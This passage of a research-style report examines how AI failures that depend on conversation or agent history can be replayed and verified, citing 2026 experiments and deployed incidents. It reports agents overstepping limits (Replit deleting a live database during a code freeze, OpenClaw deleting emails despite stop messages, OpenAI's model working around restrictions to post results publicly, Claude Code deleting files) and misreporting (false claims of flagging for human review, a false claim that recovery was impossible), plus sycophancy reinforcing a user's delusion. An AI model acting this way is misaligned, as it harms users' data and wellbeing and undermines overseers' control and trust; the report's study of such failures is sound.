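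Real conversations are often less connected than these simulations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) classified 36.4% of user messages in public chat logs as self-contained, meaning that a model could answer them without the earlier conversation. Four models, including GPT-5.2, often answered as well with only the previous exchange as with the full history, but their answers were substantially worse with no history.

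Those results are encouraging for short reports, but they measure whether a model can give a good answer, not whether it will repeat a bad one. In one logged conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data and later asked for code that used another. With its earlier reply in view, the model carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. Because an earlier reply can cause a bad answer even to a self-contained question, 36.4% is not an estimate of how many failures would be confirmed by replaying only the final prompt.

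The minimal version of an ordinary failure may therefore be a short conversation that includes one of the model's own mistakes. Finding it could take many replays. Removing each turn of a 30-turn conversation separately and replaying each shortened version ten times would already take 300 replays.

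## Experiments that replay recorded agent runs

An agent run is harder to restore than a conversation because the agent's files, databases and web sessions change along with its messages. A verifier can use a log of every model and tool call to rebuild much of that state and check whether the agent makes the same mistake again. Researchers tested this approach in several ways in 2026, and their results are the best available figures for how much a rerun from the start misses.

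### Rerunning the task or replaying the prefix

*Repair or Resample?* (August 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It ran 200 web tasks on each of AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, three frameworks in which several agents divide up the work. Some tasks involved finding information and others involved changing a website's records. All three used the same DeepSeek model at temperature zero, and 536 of the 600 runs failed.

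The team's tool, SymTrace, logs each model and tool call with its result. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the framework and answers each call with the recorded result, stopping if a new request doesn't match the logged one. At the step where the failure began, SymTrace switches to the live model and tools.

Human annotators chose that step. Three independently looked for the earliest correctable error that led to the failure, and a fourth made the final decision. All three picked the same step in 74% of cases. The prefix ends just before the chosen step, so the agent has to make the mistake again by itself. If the prefix had included the mistake, the replay would have tested only whether the agent recovered from it.

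A new run counted as a reproduction only if it contained an error with the same category, specific cause and role in the run as the original, and if the log supported the match. Language models judged this without knowing whether a run was a rerun or a replay.

| | Rerun from the start | Recorded-prefix replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in one attempt | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

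The reruns kept only the task from the original run, and they still reproduced the failure about two-thirds of the time. Many of these failures therefore recur because the task leads the agent into the same mistake. Only the difference between the replays and the reruns, about 13 percentage points for one attempt, can be credited to the preserved history. That history also includes recorded web pages, which a rerun has to fetch again, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the agents' messages and how much from what their tools returned.

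The average probably understates how much replay helps with long runs, because the prefix contained only two or three steps in 381 of the 536 cases. Replay raised the reproduction rate by 9.80 points in those cases, by 17.76 points for prefixes of four to eight steps, and by 25.69 points for longer ones. Tasks that fail late may differ in other ways from tasks that fail early, so prefix length may not explain the whole trend.

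If every failure had an 80.78% chance of recurring in each replay, all three replays would reproduce it 52.7% of the time, almost exactly the rate the team observed. The unsuccessful replays were therefore probably spread across most of the failures, with no large group that replay could never reproduce. The same calculation for reruns gives 31.4%, well below the observed 41.42%, so some failures must have recurred in nearly every rerun and others much less often.

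When a rerun did not reproduce the original failure, it usually failed in a different way. About 32% of reruns lacked the original failure, but in a separate test with up to three reruns per case, only 6.90% of cases ever succeeded. A verifier who counted any failure as a reproduction would have reported a rate above 90%. That figure would mean little, because when the team reran 54 originally successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts also failed.

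Several things kept the measured reproduction rate below 100%. On one task, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers, even at temperature zero. On another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. The team also checked 72 of the judges' decisions and confirmed five errors, all of them reproductions that the judges had missed.

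Replaying recorded results also shows the agent what it saw before without repeating its changes to the website. Suppose an agent creates a discussion thread in step 3 and posts in the wrong place in step 9. The replay returns the old message that the thread exists, but the thread is missing from the live website at step 9. Of the 200 tasks, 70 involved changing data, and the team kept every failure in the comparison whether or not this problem affected it.

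Where the prefix ends can change the failure rate considerably. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a run in which a coding agent searched for the source of a bug and settled on the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts when it continued from just before that search, and in none of 32 when it continued from just after. A verifier would see failure in 72% or 100% of replays, depending on whether the prefix included one search command.

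### How closely a replay has to match

The live model caused some of the variation in those replays. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) executed recorded code again without calling any model. The code came from all 71 failures in an archive of 147 GPT-4o runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email, music and payment apps that agents operate by writing code. Any mismatch therefore had to come from the simulated apps, the computer running them or the way the check worked.

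They ran the code under the archive's declared settings, and again with the random number generator reset before every interaction. They compared the code's printed text, its database changes, and the grader's verdict and counts of passed and failed tests. Each case had to match in two separate runs.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
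| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest rule and the declared settings, 29 of the 71 failures appeared not to reproduce. In 25 of those cases, the replay stopped because a login token looked different. AppWorld chooses each token's expiry time at random, which changes the token's text. When Liu and Lu let the code continue, 24 of the 25 cases reached the same database contents and verdict as before, and the other ran out of time. Most of the 29 failures therefore appeared not to reproduce because of the matching rule.

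The other four cases contained real differences. Their printed text and verdicts matched, but the phone database held different entries, including different password reset codes. Nobody knows whether those differences would have affected what the agent did next.

Long and complicated runs failed the strict rule most often. All 41 runs with at most one login passed under the declared settings, compared with 1 of the 30 runs that had more. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed, and none of the 20 that used several apps. Stateful failures seem most likely in these runs, so a verifier who insists on identical text could discard many of them over a detail unrelated to the failure.

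Checking only the verdict is too lenient, because the verdict can match even when the agent did not cause the failure. *VERSE* (2026) describes a system that shortens recorded coding runs and keeps a shortened version only if it fails the same tests as the full run. Of 235 shortened versions of failed runs, 5 contained no edits by the agent, so the tests failed regardless of what the agent had done.

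Two reconstructions can match on all three of Liu and Lu's checks and still behave differently later. In one case, two reconstructions had the same printed text, database contents and verdict, but when Liu and Lu ran the same short program in both, it changed a music playlist in one and was refused permission in the other. The program logged out with the most recent token and then used the token from the first login. In the reconstruction that used the declared settings, these tokens were different, so the first one still worked. In the other, resetting the random numbers had made every login produce the same token, so logging out cancelled the token the program needed.

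This could matter a good deal in recorded-prefix replay, where the agent continues from the rebuilt state and may need to log in, send a message or make a payment. It would not matter to a verifier who only wanted to confirm how the original run ended.

The timing of the check also affected the count. Liu and Lu compared the databases before the grader ran. If they had exported them afterward, only 58 of the 68 cases would have passed, even though the agent's databases were unchanged, because the grader had redirected the export tool to a different copy of the data.

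These counts come from one old version of AppWorld and one archive, so they don't estimate how often agent failures in general can be reproduced. Fixed code also can't react to a changed token, whereas a live agent might read it and act differently. When Liu and Lu tested 12 cases from another benchmark, they found no mismatches.

### Snapshots that leave out part of the state

Saving a snapshot, a complete copy of the environment, seems simpler than rebuilding the environment step by step. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested whether a restored snapshot behaves like the original run. They used a benchmark whose tools can fail at random, setting the failure rate to 5% in one test and 20% in another. A fixed script replaced the model, so the model could not cause any differences.

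They saved 24 states, restored each one five times with the same random seed, and let the script continue. The five copies of each state always behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states (38%) when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states (83%) when tools failed 20% of the time. These rates are close to the roughly 45% and 84% expected if the copies had used random numbers unrelated to the original run's.

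Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot saved the environment's data but not its position in the sequence of random numbers fixed by the seed. The original run had already used some of those numbers when they took the snapshot, but every restored copy started again from the beginning of the sequence. The copies therefore drew the same random numbers as each other, but not the same ones the original run drew after the snapshot.

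Once they saved and restored that place as well, all the differences disappeared. Replaying the recorded steps from the beginning worked equally well, because it drew the same cards on the way to the same point. Recorded-prefix replay has this advantage over a snapshot, at least where the verifier can restart with the original seed.

If a verifier restores one snapshot ten times and gets the same result each time, that shows only that the copies are consistent with each other. To check whether they are faithful, the verifier must compare at least one of them with the original run or with a state rebuilt separately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish the measured rate of agreement, which they call a replay certificate.

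The experiment does not show that such errors change conclusions about failures. The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. A model might give up or try another approach after a tool fails, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test a model. They also chose which version of the experiment to present as the main one after seeing both sets of results. In the other version, which used a single seed for all the states, the copies differed from the original even more often, in 18 and 24 of the 24 states.

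Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed and a temperature of 1, and the text differed in all four comparisons. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. Four comparisons is a very small sample, but the result fits the earlier evidence about how servers batch requests.

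Restoring a snapshot can also fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place in AppWorld, this had no effect because the program was still using the databases it held in memory. Only a separate check of the contents revealed the problem.

Some of the relevant state may predate the recording. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, includes 80 states in which an agent had made an error. Replaying the recorded actions from the start of the task failed to reproduce 15 of them. In some cases, earlier tasks had changed the order of the phone's recently used apps, so the same actions led to a different state. The team had to rebuild those 15 states from snapshots.

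Timing can also disrupt a replay. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) repeated recorded clicks and keystrokes up to three times, because a slow screen could put the replay out of sync, and excluded samples that still failed to replay. That is reasonable in a study of how agents recover from errors. If a verifier did the same with incident reports, however, the failures that depended on the hardest state to reproduce would be the first excluded.

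### How compaction changes the next action

The lunch case raised the possibility that a summary drops a rule and a verifier puts it back by restoring the full history. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how an agent's behavior changes when a summary replaces its recent history. They studied 590 points at which an AppWorld agent compacted its context. At each point, they rebuilt the state by re-running the recorded steps, then had the agent continue with either the context it had just before compaction or the new summary. They ran each version three to five times for up to five actions, giving 4,640 continuations.

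With the summary, the agent's first action ran into an error in about 11 more of every 100 continuations. The first action also repeated an earlier tool call in about 3 more of every 100, and this increase was larger at the second action. Min and colleagues then counted an action as wasted if it ran into an error or repeated an earlier call. By that measure, the summary caused 0.131 extra wasted actions per continuation after one step and 0.509 after five. Pakhomov and Nijkamp got the same figures when they reran the analysis on the released data.

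Both versions were supposed to start from the same state, but Min and colleagues confirmed only that both had used the same list of recorded steps. The snapshot experiment showed that the same starting material can lead to different states. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in their small tests of AppWorld, so a large error seems unlikely, though nobody has checked the 590 states.

Another test by Min and colleagues bears more directly on verification because it examined the last decision in a run, when the agent should recognize that it has finished. They kept the task and the decision the same and sampled the agent's next action ten times with the summary and ten times with the full history. With the tightest limit, about 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples with the summary and 66.6% with the full history.

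Suppose a user reports that an agent kept working after it had finished its task. On those figures, the failure would recur in about 55% of replays with the summary but only 33% with the full history. Under the 5-of-10 rule, the report would probably pass if replayed with the summary and fail if replayed with the full history. The agent stopped most often, in 77.2% of samples, when it had only the latest messages and no summary.

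Compaction also made results less consistent between runs. Min and colleagues ran an agent twice on each of 168 tasks. Without compaction, one run succeeded and the other failed on 16.6% of tasks. With the summary instructions from OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, that share rose to 23.8%, so a single rerun would have contradicted the first result on almost a quarter of tasks.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most compactions caused a little extra work and that serious harm was concentrated in a few. An average over hundreds of compactions is therefore weak evidence about any particular report. A verifier would need the summary the agent was using when it failed, or the context the system had summarized.

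Min and colleagues used limits of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, so their agents compacted far more often than an agent with a large context would. They measured errors and wasted actions in ordinary tasks. Their results support the idea that a summary can weaken the effect of a recent instruction, but do not show how often an agent breaks a safety rule as a result.

### Failures that depend on an agent's earlier changes

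An agent's past work stays in the files even when a summary changes what the agent knows about it. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a coding agent has to build on its own earlier changes. The researchers arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all with three bugs. The later fixes in a chain touch some of the same code as the earlier ones. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the chains from different starting points.

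| Starting point for each bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes, new conversation | 58.9% |
| The agent's own earlier changes, new conversation | 36.5% |
| The agent's own earlier changes, conversation continued | 36.9% |

GPT-5.5 fixed the first bug in a chain about equally often in both kinds of repository, since it had not yet changed anything. On the third bug, it succeeded 75.9% of the time when the repository contained correct fixes for the earlier bugs and 28.2% of the time when it contained GPT-5.5's own fixes, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

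Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them, or 48%, the same model fixed the same bug when it started from the correct code. A verifier who tested those 318 reported failures in a clean repository would have seen the agent succeed.

In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to change a particular file to fix the second bug. It wrote a script that demonstrated the bug but did not change the file. Its solution to the third bug then failed tests because the second fix was missing, although it solved the third bug when it started from the correct code. Among failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a shared file, incomplete earlier work was the cause about nine times as often as unnecessary changes.

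Continuing the conversation made almost no difference on average, although GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. The failures seem to have come mainly from the files. A replay that restored every message but used a clean repository could therefore miss most of them. Jin and colleagues did not test that combination, so the old conversation might still cause some failures even with correct code.

The 48% figure is probably too high as an estimate of state loss. Jin and colleagues do not report retrying the failed bugs from the same damaged repository, and some of those retries would have succeeded by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a control for this. It replaces an agent's action to see whether the run improves, but also replays the original action from the same point and counts only the improvement over that replay. Jin and colleagues also selected chains in which another model could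 fix more than half of the bugs from correct code, which makes failures more likely to disappear in a clean repository.

The paper also reports conflicting figures without explaining the difference. Its main results show a gap of about 22 points between correct and inherited code, but a breakdown by the source of the bugs shows gaps of only 2 to 11 points, which average about 7 or 8 when weighted by the number of chains from each source. All the results point in the same direction, and even the smaller gap would affect a count of failures, but the size of the effect is unclear.

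### Old recordings and new models

Companies often replace a model before anyone investigates a failure, and then an old recording can mislead. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a log stops describing what an agent would do once another model takes over. The experiment ran two Qwen3 models (4 billion and 14 billion parameters) on real software bugs. Gonuguntla stopped each recorded run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment by rerunning the recorded commands, and gave the recorded history to either the same model or the other one. The rebuilding worked in 707 of 708 cases, with every command succeeding or failing with the same code as before.

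The next table shows how much of the remaining log stayed valid, meaning the share of its actions that the agent repeated before first doing something different.

| Model in the log | Model that continued | After 30% of the run | After 70% of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Small | Large | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Large | Large | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Large | Small | 8.0% | 39.4% |

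The rows with the same model twice are the control. Even at temperature zero, the small model departed from its own log in more than 90% of cases and the large model in about half. Gonuguntla links this to differences in how the server stored and ran the two models. A log can therefore become inaccurate without a change of model, but changing the model made this happen much sooner. After an early change of model, about three-quarters of the runs differed at the first action, compared with 35% of the small model's control runs and 6% of the large model's.

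Replaying an old log may not show whether a new model still fails, because the log records the results of the old agent's actions. Suppose the old agent deleted a file at step 12, but the new model makes a backup at step 8. From step 9 onward, the files described in the log may no longer match the new model's files. Feeding it those logged results tests its behavior in a situation it did not create and might never reach.

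Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each change of model from how the second model had done on the same task by itself. The predictions were right 97 to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five.

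Five cases are too few to show how unreliable such predictions are in general. The agents solved only 0–3% of the tasks, and both models are small by current standards. The evidence that actions change quickly is much stronger, because it comes from hundreds of runs and doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds. Capable models might still agree more often on the obvious next step, but Gonuguntla did not test any.

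An old log is still useful for testing a repaired tool, as in Chawla and Koul's trading example, but it cannot show what a new model would decide. To test that, a verifier can restore the run to just before the failure and let the new model continue with live tools. This shows whether the new model would repeat the mistake in an unfinished session inherited from the old one. Finding out whether the new model would get into that situation by itself takes repeated reruns from the start.

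## Cases from deployed chatbots and agents

Several cases since 2023 suggest that stateful failures hurt people in ordinary use. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they don't show whether this harm occurs. Most of the cases became public through a user's own posts or a company's summary, so the damage is usually better documented than the cause.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft was running a public preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* mentions users' reports of odd and even disturbing behavior. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such behavior, describes a conversation in which a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires. The chatbot declared its love for him and insisted that he and his spouse did not love each other.

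About a week and a half into the Bing Chat preview, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each consisting of a question and its reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and that users had to clear the context before starting again. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, the model sometimes mixed up the user's question, the search and its own answers. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and later to eight.

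Microsoft evidently considered long histories a cause of the failures, since a limit on turns would not prevent a bad reply to a first message. But it did not publish failure rates before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The limit also prevented anyone from reproducing in the product a failure that needed more turns than it allowed, even with a complete transcript. Random testing would have found such failures slowly, since only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages.

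### Allan Brooks and long conversations with ChatGPT

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the chatbot convinced him he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger.

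Brooks escaped the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Gemini had not taken part in the earlier conversation, which may be why it responded differently to his story. This resembles a test in a fresh session, but Brooks had changed both the model and the history, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the full surviving transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversation for human review at OpenAI. The company confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Nobody needed to reproduce this failure to verify it, because the transcript contained the claim and OpenAI knew it was false. That method works only when the record is genuine and someone can check the claim.

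Conversation length may not explain everything that went wrong. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed to the model's strong tendency to agree with its user, which can also appear in a single reply. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion. A single-turn test might therefore have caught some of this agreeableness, but probably not a false belief that grew over three weeks.

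Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A verifier who tested a similar message in a fresh session would probably see the safer early behavior.

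OpenAI reported progress two months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), saying that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI does not say whether this is a percentage of replies or of whole conversations. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 such replies would have about a 92% chance of containing at least one bad reply, compared with 5% if 95% of whole conversations were acceptable.

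### Replaying the conversations of people who were harmed

Reporters gave longer excerpts from Brooks's chats to other chatbots to see how they would respond to him. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale with transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

The researchers cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages and selected windows in which the chatbot had shown a harmful or otherwise relevant behavior. They gave each tested model the recorded messages up to a user's turn and asked for one reply. Every test used the original transcript, so the model never continued from its own replies. This is a full-history replay, except that it leaves out anything before the window. Another model then judged each reply for one of 16 behaviors.

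At least 64% of the original replies in these windows came from GPT-4o. When Moore and colleagues gave the same histories to GPT-4o again, it misbehaved much less often.

| Type of behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o replay |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship, such as expressing romantic interest | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic, such as attributing grand significance to the user's ideas | 62.2% | 35.5% |
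| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

These figures imply that between 42% and 58% of the original failures involving delusional behavior recurred in the replay. The upper limit assumes that every reply showing the behavior in the replay also showed it originally (50.3 is 58% of 86.2). The lower limit assumes that the 13.8% of replies originally free of the behavior all showed it in the replay, which leaves 36.5% that showed it both times (42% of 86.2). A verifier who made one attempt at each would therefore have missed roughly half of these failures, even with up to 20 messages of real history.

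Some of the drop was inevitable, because Moore and colleagues chose windows in which the original replies were bad. They also suggest that the replay lacked system prompts, memory from other chats or the exact version of the model. About a quarter of the original replies came from unidentified models, so the replay may sometimes have used the wrong one. The figures cannot show how much each cause contributed.

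The choice of windows may also have hidden some of the effect of history. Moore and colleagues preferred windows that a reader could understand without the earlier conversation, which probably excluded many of the failures that depended most on that conversation.

A separate test gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the usual window and 41.1% when the 350 messages before that window were included. The longer test could use only conversations with that many earlier messages, so the two rates may come from somewhat different conversations.

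Moore and colleagues also estimated the effect of conversation length after accounting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior. An extra 100 messages made delusional behavior about 4 percentage points more likely and relationship behavior about 6 points more likely, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm.

### Effects that carry over to a later chat

A chatbot's response in a new chat can depend on earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a person may show signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related request in another, where it looks harmless. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could use "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a model writes for rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

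OpenAI tested the change on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, using simulated high-risk situations that developed over several conversations. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases about harming others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates or say whether these figures are percentage points. These are test results rather than a real incident involving a user, but they show how stored notes can affect how a deployed product behaves in a later session.

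A verifier who lacks the earlier conversation may reproduce ChatGPT's answer word for word and still reject the report, because the answer is dangerous only in light of what the user said the day before. This error differs from those discussed so far because the verifier needs the history to judge the answer, not just to reproduce it.

These notes also make ChatGPT more careful, so a test from a new account could show more failures than the reporter's own account would. But a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent user as dangerous. Some mistakes seem likely, since the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations. A failure caused by a mistaken note would probably not reproduce on another account, or on the same account after the note expired.

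### The deleted Replit database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been using it for more than a week in July 2025 when it deleted his live database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

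The evidence comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) describes messages in which the agent admitted violating his instructions. The agent also told him he could not restore the database, but when he tried a rollback, it worked. Its explanation of why it deleted the database may be just as unreliable.

The access Replit gave the agent may have been the earlier state that mattered most. Lemkin complained that the product did not cleanly separate test and live data and that it offered no way to enforce a freeze. His freeze was apparently only a written instruction, which the agent could disregard. A technical lock would have protected the database whether the agent forgot the instruction, misunderstood it or made a rare random error.

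Lemkin wrote on July 20 that the agent had violated another freeze seconds after he complained about the problem. A repeated violation is less likely to be explained by a single unlucky output, but it is not a controlled reproduction because the conversation and the project had both changed by then.

Recovering the data may also have made the failure harder to investigate. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a rollback discards later database changes and "AI conversation context". A customer who restores a lost database this way could delete the messages that a verifier needs. Replit might still have its own logs, but the customer would have only what they had already copied.

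### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had used the same process on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages without approval.

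In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Her explanation is plausible because Min and colleagues found that a summary could weaken the effect of a recent instruction. The summary from that compaction would be much stronger evidence, but the public record consists mainly of Yue's posts and screenshots.

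Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent three messages telling the agent to stop, but it continued. The loss of an older instruction through compaction does not easily explain this, because the stop messages were new. The software may not have passed them to the model until the model had finished a series of actions, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. Only a log of the model's inputs could show which happened.

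Another user suggested that Yue had left standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one. She said she had not worked this out.

When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This reply is weak evidence against the compaction explanation. Her question mentioned the rule, so the agent could have said it remembered the rule even if compaction had removed the original instruction.

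The successful weeks with the test inbox do not prove that inbox size caused the failure either. If the agent had a 5% chance of breaking the rule on each run, it would complete 20 runs without a failure about 36% of the time. The two inboxes probably also contained different kinds of mail. Separating these causes would require restoring the real inbox and running the agent on it many times, with and without compaction.

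Even the amount of damage is unclear. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. The wording of Yue's instruction to the agent also varies. Fortune (2026) quotes it as "Confirm before acting", while her longer account gives it as "don’t action until I tell you to". All of these accounts go back to Yue, so having several of them adds little evidence.

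### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one of the more informative cases, which occurred during limited internal use of the model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The model can work by itself for very long periods.

During one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

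OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of failure, and earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. But OpenAI does not attribute the GitHub post to forgetting, and the conflicting instructions are a simpler explanation.

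Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gave no counts. In a footnote, it warned that the model might not repeat an action each time, because of randomness and because the reconstructed environments were imperfect.

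OpenAI controlled the model and the deployment, yet that footnote shows it did not expect every replay to reproduce the original failure. An outside reporter has much less access and could hardly meet a stricter reporting standard.

### Two file deletions by Claude

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to modify only a test copy. The folders contained a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, and Claude misread where the test copy ended. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged. If this explanation is right, the failure depended on the state of the file system, which even a complete record of the conversation might not have included.

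An incident two months later gives less reason to suspect that earlier turns contributed to the failure. On November 4, University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox, whose version history Claude could not reach. A verifier might well reproduce this failure with only the request and a copy of the folder. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude as blaming its "carelessness", but that explanation doesn't identify which step went wrong.

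### What the last prompt alone would probably show

None of the published accounts of these incidents reports a final-prompt replay, so everything in the last column below is inference.

| Case | What a fresh session would lack | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | The long exchange about the chatbot's desires | An ordinary reply |
| Brooks | Three weeks of growing agreement | More doubt about the formula, perhaps with some flattery |
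| Replit | The freeze, the project and the live database | Nothing to delete |
| OpenClaw | The full inbox and the compacted history | The agent waits for approval |
| OpenAI's long-running model | The restrictions and the conflicting benchmark instructions | No public post |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | The link between the folders | Changes only to the test copy |

The OpenClaw replay could be especially misleading. Yue's last message before the deletions began may have been the request containing the rule that the agent later broke. If so, a verifier who sent that message in a fresh session would probably see the agent wait, and might conclude that Yue was mistaken.

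Sending the full conversation would probably help most with Bing and Brooks. It would help much less with the agent cases, where the failures also depended on a large inbox, a live database, a linked folder or restrictions that the model could get around. For OpenAI's model, the original task may have been the only user message, so the conversation might add nothing to the final prompt. That prompt could produce the same failure if the environment were restored and the model had an hour to work.

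### Why these cases do not give a rate

In real use, failures that seem to depend on earlier state have caused people to lose data and contributed to serious psychological harm. The cases cannot show how common such failures are, because nobody counted the similar conversations and runs that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. 188 cases would be alarming among 10,000 runs but very few among 10 billion. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

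Figures with a known denominator often measure something other than history-dependent failures in deployed systems. SmarterArticles cites an October 2026 experiment in which agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of runs, but these were test runs, and the figure includes every kind of overstepping. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate counts people who may have been in distress, most of whom may have received appropriate replies.

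Unusual cases also get more publicity. Yue's job made her lost emails newsworthy, and Lemkin already had an audience of software entrepreneurs. If someone's assistant sends one unwanted lunch invitation, the error is unlikely to appear in an incident database.

The published accounts also do not describe a company rejecting any of these reports because a replay failed. Brooks repeatedly contacted OpenAI's support staff, described his psychological harm and sent excerpts from the conversation. According to Nolan's description of Adler's analysis, most replies were generic or misdirected, and some offered advice on personalization settings. Support staff did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team, so a better replay rule would not have helped him.

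## How failures of whole trajectories could be verified

Someone checking a report like Brooks's or Yue's may want to know whether the failure happened, how often it would happen again from the same state, what in the history caused it, or whether a repair works. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and some kinds take much more work to gather than others.

| Method | What it preserves | Main cost | Claim it can support |
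|---|---|---|---|
| Log check | The company's own record of the session | Access to private data | The failure happened |
| Repeated full-history replay | The messages, in order | One model reply per replay | The model fails at this rate after this history |
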